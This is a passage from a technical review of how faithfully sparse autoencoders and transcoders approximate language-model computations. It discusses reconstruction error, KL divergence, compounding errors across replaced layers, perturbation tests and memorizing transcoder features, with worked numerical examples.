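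The dominant direction also uses up the SAE's capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in a standard SAE were at least partly aligned with that direction. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the component along that direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction unchanged. The error in the other directions fell by a third in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in other models. Across the affected models, the damage to the language model fell by up to 44%.

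The problem depends on how people prepare the data. In published SAEs for the Qwen family, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the headline figure, but this fell to about 1.03 times after Delisle and Tan left out activations of extreme length. Engels and colleagues studied Gemma 2 and Llama SAEs, for which the typical factor was between 1.02 and 1.05, so massive activations probably don't explain the structure they found.

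### How well size predicts damage

Among similar SAEs, smaller errors do less damage to the output. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active features fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary, the KL divergence and the increase in loss both followed a clean power law in the squared error. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active features after training. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest features, did less damage than other types.

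*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found almost no relationship between reconstruction error and wrong predictions in a more demanding task, predicting what happens when several features change together. For prompts pooled across six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 with two measures of wrong predictions. A measure of how well the features' effects combine had stronger correlations, from 0.20 to 0.43. The evidence is from a single site, but it suggests that choosing the SAE with the lowest squared error would not help much with such predictions.

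*ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstruction error can lower the model's cross-entropy loss below that of the original activations. The paper splits this error into a part within a subspace relevant to prediction and a part orthogonal to that subspace. Adding the first part back lowered the loss by 0.111, so the SAE had lost some useful information. The paper attributes the improvement over the original activations to the absence of the second part. A lower loss does not make the reconstruction more faithful, because an explanation of the altered model would miss mistakes that the original makes.

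### Why "loss recovered" flatters

With $L_{\text{orig}}$ for the original's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ for the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ for the loss when the activation is set to zero, the loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{orig}}} .$$

Even a poor reconstruction gets a high score, because the score's zero point is the loss when the residual stream is set to zero. That erases everything the model has computed so far, which makes the loss very large.

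Gao and colleagues instead proposed measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Their largest SAE had 16 million features and read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but with it inserted, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

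A made-up example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the original model's loss is 2.0, and zeroing the activations raises it to 12.0. If the SAE raises the loss to only 2.18, it recovers $(12.0-2.18)/10$, or 98.2%. Now suppose that 0.5 of the original loss is unavoidable and the other 1.5 falls with training compute $C$ as $C^{-0.05}$. With a tenth of the compute, the second part would be $10^{0.05}\approx1.12$ times as large, and the total would again be about 2.18. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in training compute.

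The compute measure gives a better sense of scale, but it needs a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model family. It is still based on average loss, so it can hide disagreement on individual prompts, and an SAE that lowers the loss would score above 100%. It is therefore most useful alongside the KL divergence, to show how serious the drop in performance is.

### Training on the effect instead of the squared error

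If the length of an error is a poor guide to its effect, one remedy is to train the dictionary on the effect itself. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three losses, each with the same kind of sparsity penalty:

- The *local* loss penalizes the squared error at the SAE's own layer, as usual.
- The *end-to-end* loss penalizes only the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE.
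- The *downstream* loss adds to the end-to-end loss the squared differences between the activations of the two runs at all later layers.

The original model stayed frozen throughout. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues picked out three SAEs that did similar damage:

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
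| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both new methods raised the loss less than 45% as much as local training did. Local SAEs therefore use many of their features to represent details of the activation that hardly affect the output.

With pure end-to-end training, activations at every later layer differed from the original network's far more than with local SAEs, so the model may reach the same output through different computations. This is a serious drawback for explaining the original network. The features also changed considerably when training was repeated from a different random start. Adding the downstream loss largely fixed both problems. Errors in the later layers were then about as small as with local SAEs, and the features were stable between runs. Both end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long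 to train as local SAEs.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a way to get most of the benefit with much less compute. After ordinary training, Karvonen trained the SAE on a combination of squared error and KL divergence for a final 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical run. This cut the increase in loss by 20–50%. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, about the simplest change possible, achieved more than half of the improvement. Small extra layers after the SAE achieved about 60% of it, but added little once the SAE had received the final training. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple error that several methods can correct. A correction this small can't supply thousands of missing features, so part of the damage must have a simpler cause.

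Lower loss did not reliably make the features more useful. On SAEBench, a collection of interpretability tests, the short final training made older ReLU-based SAEs better at detecting concepts and at separating related facts, such as a city's country and its language, but worse at removing a false correlation from a classifier. Changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs that Karvonen trained on the combined loss from the beginning scored notably lower on several tests, despite similar loss. Braun and colleagues had found no loss of interpretability, but they used automated descriptions of features, which measure something else. Karvonen suggests that features that are easy to read may score better on these tests than features the model uses. That is possible, but it would be hard to tell whether this was the cause or the features were simply worse.

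Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end features to affect the output more strongly than local ones. But when they moved GPT-2's activations along single feature directions, pure end-to-end features had the weakest effect of the three types. A dictionary's features can thus produce the right output together even though its individual directions are not especially influential. There is also some evidence that end-to-end training fits the conditions it takes place under. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model's weights instead of its activations. They report that their method works better than end-to-end methods when the evaluation differs from the training.

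These errors may be one reason for such fragility. End-to-end SAEs make large errors that hardly change the output, as their training loss allows. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of around 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The training seems to place reconstructions in a region around the original activation where the output hardly changes, possibly near the region's edge. If so, an error that is harmless when only one layer is replaced leaves less room for errors from other replaced layers.

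## What happens when many layers are replaced at once?

A replacement model approximates every MLP, so the errors of all of them reach the output together. For small errors, the single-layer formula for the KL divergence extends to this case. Let $v_k$ be the error of replaced layer $k$ once the later layers have carried it to the logits, scaled so that this error alone causes a divergence of $\tfrac12\|v_k\|^2$. With several layers replaced,

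$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2=\sum_k \tfrac12\|v_k\|^2+\sum_{j<k} v_j\cdot v_k .$$

The first sum on the right is the prediction from single-layer tests. The second depends on whether the errors point the same way. Four equal errors cause about four times the divergence of one if their directions are unrelated, and 16 times as much if they are aligned. Opposite errors can cancel. The average increase in loss behaves the same way when the original model's probabilities are well calibrated.

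The formula leaves out that earlier errors also shift the later approximations' inputs, which can make their own errors much larger.

### Three test protocols

Researchers can test a set of replaced layers in three ways:

- *Single-layer:* replace one MLP and leave the rest of the network unchanged. This isolates the damage from that layer's error.
- *Clean-input:* replace every MLP, but compute each layer's features from the original network's residual stream on the same text. The errors meet at the output, where they can add up or cancel, but no approximation receives an unfamiliar input.
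- *Error-propagating:* replace every MLP and compute the features from the altered stream. This is how the full replacement model runs.

A two-layer network whose stream is a single number shows how the results can disagree. The stream starts at 1. The first MLP adds 1, and the second adds half of its input, so the output is 3. Two replacements each add only 0.9 at the first layer. At the second layer, the "brittle" one adds 1 if its input is at least 1.95 and nothing otherwise. The "compensating" one adds 3 minus its input. When the second layer receives the original network's input of 2, both correctly add 1.

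| Replacement | Layer 1 only | Layer 2 only | Both, clean inputs | Both, errors propagating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 2.85 | 3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Compensating | 2.85 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |

The two replacements get the same results in the single-layer and clean-input tests. The brittle replacement fails only when its second layer receives 1.9 instead of 2. The compensating replacement gets a perfect score in the error-propagating test because its second layer corrects the first layer's error. But that second layer's output falls as its input rises, while the original layer's output rises. A replacement can therefore score well on clean inputs but fail when earlier layers introduce errors, or score well when errors propagate even though its individual approximations are wrong.

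Some published checks are weaker than the single-layer test. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated both the attention and the MLP in all 15 layers of a Leela Chess Zero network. To assess faithfulness, they compared each module's output with its approximation, and every approximation explained more than 60% of the variance. This comparison doesn't measure how the approximations affect the chosen move or how the errors from all 30 combine. Their steering experiments add or remove features in the original network's stream, so those results don't depend on the approximations working together.

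### How accurate the cross-layer transcoders were

Ameisen and colleagues report both a reconstruction error and a test with propagating errors for their 18-layer research model. The model's largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), with 10 million features, had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. Both reconstruction errors were measured on clean inputs.

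The 50% agreement on the top next token, mentioned earlier, comes from the test with propagating errors. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out easy cases. They sampled prompts and next tokens from an open dataset that resembles pretraining text, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Almost any replacement would get the end of a common phrase right, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes such easy tokens.

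The 50% figure could occur even if errors didn't grow from layer to layer. This model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer has none. If each replacement independently had a 4% chance of changing the top token, the token would stay the same through all 17 about half of the time ($0.96^{17}\approx0.50$). Agreement improved with the number of features, and CLTs did better than single-layer transcoders.

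### Completeness and replacement scores

A single serious error anywhere can change the top token, so Ameisen and colleagues also use two less strict scores. These scores, computed from the attribution graph of the local replacement model, measure how much of the computation runs through features and how much comes from error nodes.

The calculation first takes the absolute value of every edge weight and divides it by the total for all edges into the same node. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on every other:

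$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. Each step is 80% explained, so completeness is 0.8. But only $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ of the influence leads back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.64.

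In the earlier example graph, the CLT's replacement score was 0.61 and its completeness score was 0.80. On the same prompt, single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. The two methods explained each step almost equally well but differed greatly over the whole path. Path length could explain this. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. If every step kept the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$, close to the actual values. The numbers come from two different prompts, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes more from shorter paths than from more accurate steps. If the original network really takes the longer route, as in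 the XOR example, the CLT's graph scores higher but is less faithful.

Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. On an acronym prompt, a lenient setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.87, while the default kept 55 and gave 0.70.

Error nodes also supply a large share of the input to features in graphs for an image model. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from random noise and a text prompt in four steps. The network handles text and image in separate streams in its early blocks, and the researchers trained 32 transcoders, one per stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each graph explains the input to one feature. For features in the image stream, other features supplied 46% of that input and error nodes 30%. Part of the 30% is influence from features that the algorithm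 did not have the budget to trace further, rather than reconstruction error. For features in the text stream, other features supplied 84%.

Mazur and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features while the model generated images. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. Only the MLPs containing the changed features ran as transcoders, and the rest of the network was left unchanged. The results therefore support the role of these features, but they are not evidence that all 32 transcoders could work together. Replacing all 32 MLPs at once would be a severe test, because the image model runs the whole network four times and passes its errors from one step to the next.

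### Trained for one protocol, tested under another

Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire compared all three protocols on a small model with four layers, 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. They trained transcoders for its MLPs under each protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, then tested each set under all three. Training always minimized the KL divergence between the outputs of the altered and original models. The table gives the increase in loss for transcoders that cover one layer each.

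| Training protocol | Tested the same way | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |

An increase of 2.9 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to about one eighteenth of its previous value. Testing the clean-input transcoders only on clean inputs would have shown an increase of 0.18 and suggested an excellent replacement. CLTs showed the same pattern. For the researchers' own decomposition of the model's weights, the increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 under all three protocols.

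Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with propagating errors learn to compensate for them, like the second replacement in the two-layer example. Each one learns its MLP's computation together with a correction for the usual errors of earlier transcoders. When the inputs are clean, those errors are missing, so the correction makes the output less accurate. Transcoders trained on clean inputs can probably learn similar corrections. A later transcoder doesn't receive the earlier errors during this training, but it can often predict them from the original stream, because the same input always produces the same error.

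The single-layer transcoders are the best test of whether errors compound, since none of them could learn to correct another. If their effects on the loss simply added up, four of them would raise it by four times the single-layer average, or 0.52 to 0.76. The measured increase was 0.56 to 0.99, which is 8% to 30% more if the ends of the two ranges correspond. Fully aligned errors would have caused an increase of four times the simple sum. The errors therefore interact only modestly, at least over four layers.

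### Less variance explained, better predictions

If much of the damage comes from unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to keep the inputs familiar. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that replace the residual stream at several layers. The stream at a later layer consists largely of what was already there earlier, so separately trained SAEs all spend part of their dictionaries on the same information. The researchers first fitted a linear map with an offset from each selected layer to the next, and then trained the later SAE only on the residual, the part that this map fails to predict:

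$$r_{m+1}=h_{m+1}-(A_m h_m+c_m), \qquad \hat h_{m+1}=A_m\hat h_m+c_m+\hat r_{m+1}.$$

When all the SAEs run together, residualization subtracts $A_m\hat h_m+c_m$ from the current stream to form the input to the encoder at layer $m+1$. Suppose the reconstruction at layer $m$ is off by $e$. If the layers in between turn this error into $A_m e$, the subtraction removes it, and the encoder gets the same input as in the original network. The reconstruction at layer $m+1$ still contains the error, because it adds $A_m\hat h_m$ back in.

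Poduval and colleagues replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B with SAEs that had between 40 and 320 active features. Residualized SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%), but with clean inputs they gave the model a lower loss at every setting. With 320 active features, the model's loss with residualized SAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model. When errors propagated, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features, but residualized ones did better with 160 or 320.

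The difference was larger in Gemma 2 9B, with four to seven of the 42 layers replaced and 160 active features per replaced layer. When errors propagated, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37, and residualized SAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. With clean inputs, residualized SAEs raised it by only 0.026 to 0.058.

That last range is less impressive than it looks. An SAE on the residual stream overwrites everything there, so in a clean-input test with ordinary SAEs, the last one erases the effects of all earlier ones and is the only one the test measures. In the residualized version, earlier errors reach the last reconstruction through the linear maps, but they still don't pass through the network's own layers.

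Poduval and colleagues also measured how the layers interact by subtracting the sum of the single-layer increases in loss from the joint increase. Compounding errors would make this difference positive. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, it was strongly negative, especially with few active features. This may be because a later SAE can remove some of the earlier damage when it rewrites the stream, or because one bad reconstruction can ruin a prediction so thoroughly that a second adds little loss. With 80 or more active features, the difference was much closer to zero for residualized SAEs. Their joint loss is therefore easier to predict from single-layer tests, but not necessarily small.

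The comparison also favors the residualized SAEs because their reconstruction at the fourth layer uses features from all four dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own. The linear maps that connect the dictionaries are not sparse, so people can no longer interpret part of what passes between layers. Residualized features were usually better for detecting concepts but worse for removing a false correlation from a classifier.

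### Neurons with larger errors and better outputs

Reconstruction and joint performance came apart again when Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built a replacement model out of the network's own neurons. At every layer and token they kept only the most active neurons, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. The original output matrix turns the remaining activations into a vector $y$, and a trained square matrix $W$ with an offset $b$ then corrects it:

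$$\hat y = W y + b .$$

Without the correction, pruned neurons had higher reconstruction error and KL divergence than transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons' fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. With the correction, pruned neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders but still had higher reconstruction error. Adding a term that passes the MLP's input directly to its output reduced the reconstruction error but left the KL divergence about the same. The advantage in KL divergence also appeared in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

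The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the correction was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, and the transcoders got no such correction. Karvonen's short final training of SAEs showed how much difference such training can make. A fairer comparison would give transcoders the same linear correction and training.

Pruned neurons may also work better than transcoder features on shifted inputs. Each neuron keeps its original weights, so it responds to an altered stream exactly as it would have in the original network. A transcoder feature is trained only to give the right output on the original network's activations. Reconstruction error measured on those activations would not reflect this difference, but the KL divergence would be affected once errors propagate. The stable results that Bushnaq and colleagues got from a model's own weights fit this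 explanation.

The methods ranked differently in attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons had lower replacement scores than the public Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than TopK transcoders. The score is based on the influence of error nodes in a model where every error has already been corrected, so it doesn't measure how well the network would run without those corrections.

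### Do the losses fit compounding?

The near-additive losses in the four-layer model show that errors from different layers don't strongly reinforce each other. They don't rule out later layers amplifying each error, because any such amplification would already be included in the single-layer losses. To detect it, researchers would have to introduce errors of equal size and similar direction at different layers and check whether the earlier ones increase the loss more.

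The stronger evidence is for compounding through the approximations themselves. Let $\hat F_\ell$ be the replaced layer, $\hat J_\ell$ its Jacobian and $\varepsilon^0_\ell$ its error on the original network's activations. For a per-layer replacement, the gap between the two streams can be written as

$$\delta_\ell=\hat F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}+\delta_{\ell-1})-F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\approx \hat J_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1}+\varepsilon^0_\ell .$$

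This is the earlier recursion with the error divided differently. Published reconstruction errors do measure $\varepsilon^0_\ell$, but the replacement's Jacobian, not the original's, then determines how fast the gap grows. Training on reconstruction error alone barely constrains that Jacobian. In the earlier example, with 18 layers and an aligned error of 0.01 at each, the final gap is 0.18 if the layers pass errors on unchanged. If the approximations stretch errors by 10% more per layer, the gap is 0.46. A clean-input test can't detect this difference because it never feeds the gap into the approximations. Extra stretching fits the jump from 0.18 to around 3 for the clean-input transcoders, although errors that large are probably beyond the range of a linear formula.

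Better training has reduced the joint loss considerably. In the four-layer model, training with propagating errors reduced the increase to 0.32, from at least 0.56 for transcoders trained one layer at a time. Residualization roughly halved the increase in Gemma. But even in Gemma's best result, replacing only a few of its 42 layers cuts the average probability of the correct token by more than half.

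End-to-end training also makes transcoder features less reproducible, as Braun and colleagues had found for SAEs without the downstream loss. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders twice from different random starts and matched each feature in one run with the most similar feature in the other. Single-layer transcoders trained on reconstruction error had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched features, compared with 0.44 for those trained on the model's output. For CLTs, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.35. The researchers are unsure how much these numbers matter, since a network may have several equally good decompositions. But if two runs produce similar outputs from different features, the output alone can't determine which features describe the original network.

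## Does the replacement respond to changes as the network does?

A replacement model can match a network's outputs exactly and still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function from the original's. They trained their CLTs only for accuracy and sparsity, which doesn't directly reward using the same steps as the network. To compare mechanisms, researchers change an activation partway through the computation in both models and compare the later effects.

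Two versions of one network can have the same outputs but differ internally. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives the example of a small recurrent network that computes parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of ones). The researchers ran the network on two sequences, copied the activations of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and counted how often the output switched to the second sequence's parity. At one checkpoint in training, they had to copy at least four units for this to work 90% of the time. At another, three were enough. The network's accuracy was 100% or just below it at both checkpoints. The success rate for the best set of three units may have risen only slightly, from just under 90% to just over, but the network's accuracy did not reflect any change.

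### Testing a graph on the original network

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, but researchers can test its predictions on the original model. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and replaced them with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that such a check is partly independent of the replacement, because the features come from the transcoder but researchers measure the effect in the original model's output. If the transcoder misrepresented the computation, the graph would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

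Ameisen and colleagues call their usual procedure constrained patching:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a feature, a new activation for it and a range of layers. Calculate how the new activation changes what the feature writes to each MLP output in that range.
3. Add these changes to the recorded MLP outputs and hold the results fixed.
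4. Run the original's later layers as usual, with the recorded attention patterns, and compare the later features and the output with the graph's predictions.

One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit features but left the approximate-size features mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. These results support the separation into paths more than they support any exact account of the arithmetic.

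Some of the agreement in these tests is almost automatic. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, so the graph predicts that changing $a_s$ by $\Delta$ changes the input to $t$ by $\Delta\,w_{s\to t}$. With attention frozen, the original network carries the change to $t$ along the same linear routes used to calculate $w_{s\to t}$. Ameisen and colleagues say that this nearly forces direct effects to match, and that a match is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where $t$ reads the stream. The informative results are the indirect effects. If the graph contains a chain from A to B to C to an output token, suppressing A will weaken B almost regardless of how the original network works, but whether C and the token then change depends on the original network's MLPs.

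For a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the relative change in each later feature. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up all paths between two features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.72. Influence scores also predicted an ablation's effect on the output distribution better than direct edges or the feature's activation did.

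A correlation of 0.72 means the graphs are fairly good at identifying which features matter to which others. But it is probably partly due to the direct effects that the procedure nearly guarantees. It also ignores the sign of each effect, because the researchers took absolute values, and it compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right.

### Why coarse interventions succeed

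The individual case studies mostly confirmed the graphs, but Ameisen and colleagues explain that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests were less specific than the graphs' predictions. In principle, a graph predicts the effect of any single feature, at any layer, on any other. The researchers usually changed a whole group of related features together, checked only whether later features and outputs moved in the expected direction, and tried several layer ranges before choosing the one with the largest effect.

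Testing features as a group can hide errors in the predictions for individual features. Suppose that six features each raise a later feature by 1 according to the graph, while their true effects are 0.2, 0.5, 1.5, −0.1, 0.8 and 1.1. Suppressing all six lowers the later feature by 4 instead of the predicted 6. The test counts as a success because the direction is right, even though most of the individual predictions are poor and one has the wrong sign.

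The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the output, because setting them to zero did too little. In an acronym example, reversing the sign of one feature's activation hardly affected the answer, and only multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. They suspect that even features with the right role capture only part of the mechanism. That is plausible, but a strong push can also take the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, where a successful prediction is weaker evidence of how the network normally computes.

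### The same push in both models

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They applied the same perturbation to it and to the original, at a single token position and with attention frozen in both, and compared the changes at every later layer. The two models agree exactly before the perturbation, so any difference afterwards is a difference in how they respond. There were three kinds of perturbation:

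- *An encoder direction.* They added to the residual stream the vector to which one of the CLT's features responds. The replacement is most sensitive to these directions.
- *A random direction.* Such a vector may lie mostly in dimensions that the network hardly uses.
- *An upstream feature.* They changed the activation of an earlier feature and let the effect spread. They consider this the closest to what happens on ordinary text.

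Let $R$ be the change in the original's activations at some later layer and $Q$ the change in the replacement's. The cosine similarity between them measures whether the two changes point the same way. The normalized error also depends on their lengths. With $\rho=\|Q\|/\|R\|$,

$$\frac{\|Q-R\|^2}{\|R\|^2}=1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos(Q,R).$$

One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. A replacement that did not respond at all would have an error of 1. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of exactly 0.4, so at this point the replacement's response is about the right size and most of the mismatch is in its direction. Across layers and kinds of perturbation, the cosine for the largest CLT was between about 0.6 and 0.8, so 0.8 is at the favourable end.

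The agreement decayed over further layers. The direction got worse gradually, while the size of the response could be far off. If the cosine falls to 0.5 and the replacement's response is three times too long, the formula gives an error of 7, much worse than not responding. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. Suppose a perturbation is as long as the stream and at right angles to it. Adding it makes the stream 1.41 times as long, so the original network divides everything by a number 1.41 times as large. The local replacement still divides by the recorded number, so the next component receives a perturbation 41% too strong.

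Larger dictionaries did not make the replacement's response to changes more accurate. In the largest CLTs, the direction of the response was slightly less accurate and the errors in its size were worse, even though larger CLTs reconstruct activations better and match the original network's top token more often. So output faithfulness can improve while mechanistic faithfulness stays the same or declines. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines to CLTs. Their normalized error was lower after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster after several layers.

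In these results, predictions from a graph are reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

### A transcoder that memorizes

In a large model, nobody knows the true mechanism, so a failed perturbation test doesn't reveal what went wrong. Olah's absolute-value model avoids this problem because its mechanism fits in one line:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

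Each coordinate of the input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive side and one for the negative side of each coordinate. The feature that memorizes an answer appeared when Olah repeated the point $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$ in the training data, even when the copies made up only 5% of it.

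The sparsity penalty favors the memorized solution because it needs only one active feature at $p$, while the faithful solution needs three, one for each nonzero coordinate. The three ordinary features remain, but their input directions rotate until they no longer activate at $p$. When Olah varied the share of copies and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorization depended on the product of the two. Text from the internet contains many repeated passages, so the same incentive probably exists when people train transcoders on language models. A transcoder's memorization is harder to recognize there, because language models also memorize text, and a faithful transcoder should have features for the passages that the language model has memorized.

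A simple version of the memorizing feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which equals 1 at $p$ and adds its value to the first three outputs. The Jacobians of the original and the transcoder, restricted to these three coordinates, are then

$$J_{\text{orig}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both models output (1, 1, 1) at $p$. If $x_1$ drops to 0.9, the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Any perturbation test near $p$ would detect the difference.

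### Penalizing the wrong Jacobian

The remedy that Olah tested is the one that improved learned models of chaotic systems, a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 ,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that the squares of all entries are added up. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would be far too expensive. But if $v$ is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\|(J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}})v\|^2$ equals the same sum, and automatic differentiation can compute the product with a single vector cheaply. In the example, the two Jacobians differ by 1 in six entries, so the penalty is 6. With entries of $+1$ or $-1$ in $v$, the estimate is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is again 6.

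With this penalty, the memorizing feature vanished, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated. Olah presents the method as a sign that the problem is tractable, not as the final solution, and raises two difficulties.

A transcoder might learn to match the Jacobian without changing its mechanism. For example, a feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x_1-99.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x_1=1$ but a slope of 100. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds 1 to the derivative but only 0.0001 to the value. A sparsity penalty proportional to activation barely penalizes such a feature. Researchers studying adversarial attacks call the same trick gradient masking. Olah reports that the tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, makes the trick much less advantageous.

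The other difficulty is that matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for everything else the neurons help represent. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would include the side effects of superposition along with the mechanism. This argument is informal, and it makes a low score for Jacobian agreement hard to interpret, because the transcoder could have the wrong mechanism or could have left out the side effects.

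### When a CLT turns two steps into one

Memorization changes the computation within a layer, but a CLT can also remove a step between layers, as it did in the hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Besides the four features that looked up the true answer, the CLT had four that detected a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding outputs. All eight read the inputs directly, so the CLT computed the XORs and the final answer in parallel. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only the first layer's results, as in the original network.

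One reader objected that a single-step CLT might be perfectly good for this task, since one wide layer can compute the function. The researchers replied that people use a CLT to learn how the original network solved the task, not for perfect reconstruction. The reader also thought the example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature in the middle layer. The researchers agreed that it had, but said this was not an accident, because the training loss favours solutions that miss such features.

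A more practical suggestion was to try inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$, on which an unfaithful circuit should give wrong answers. For example, a simple lookup feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, matches the original's output for the combination $(1,-1,1,-1)$. But at $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$, $c=d=0$, it outputs 0, while the original's first XOR neuron outputs 2 and the second layer outputs 1. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the suggestion and thought it might also work for real language models. However, as in his example of the two ways to multiply, different procedures can agree on every input. A large enough lookup table could also approximate the original on the new inputs, as closely as one likes within any limited range. A replacement could therefore give the right answers on unfamiliar inputs and still be unfaithful.

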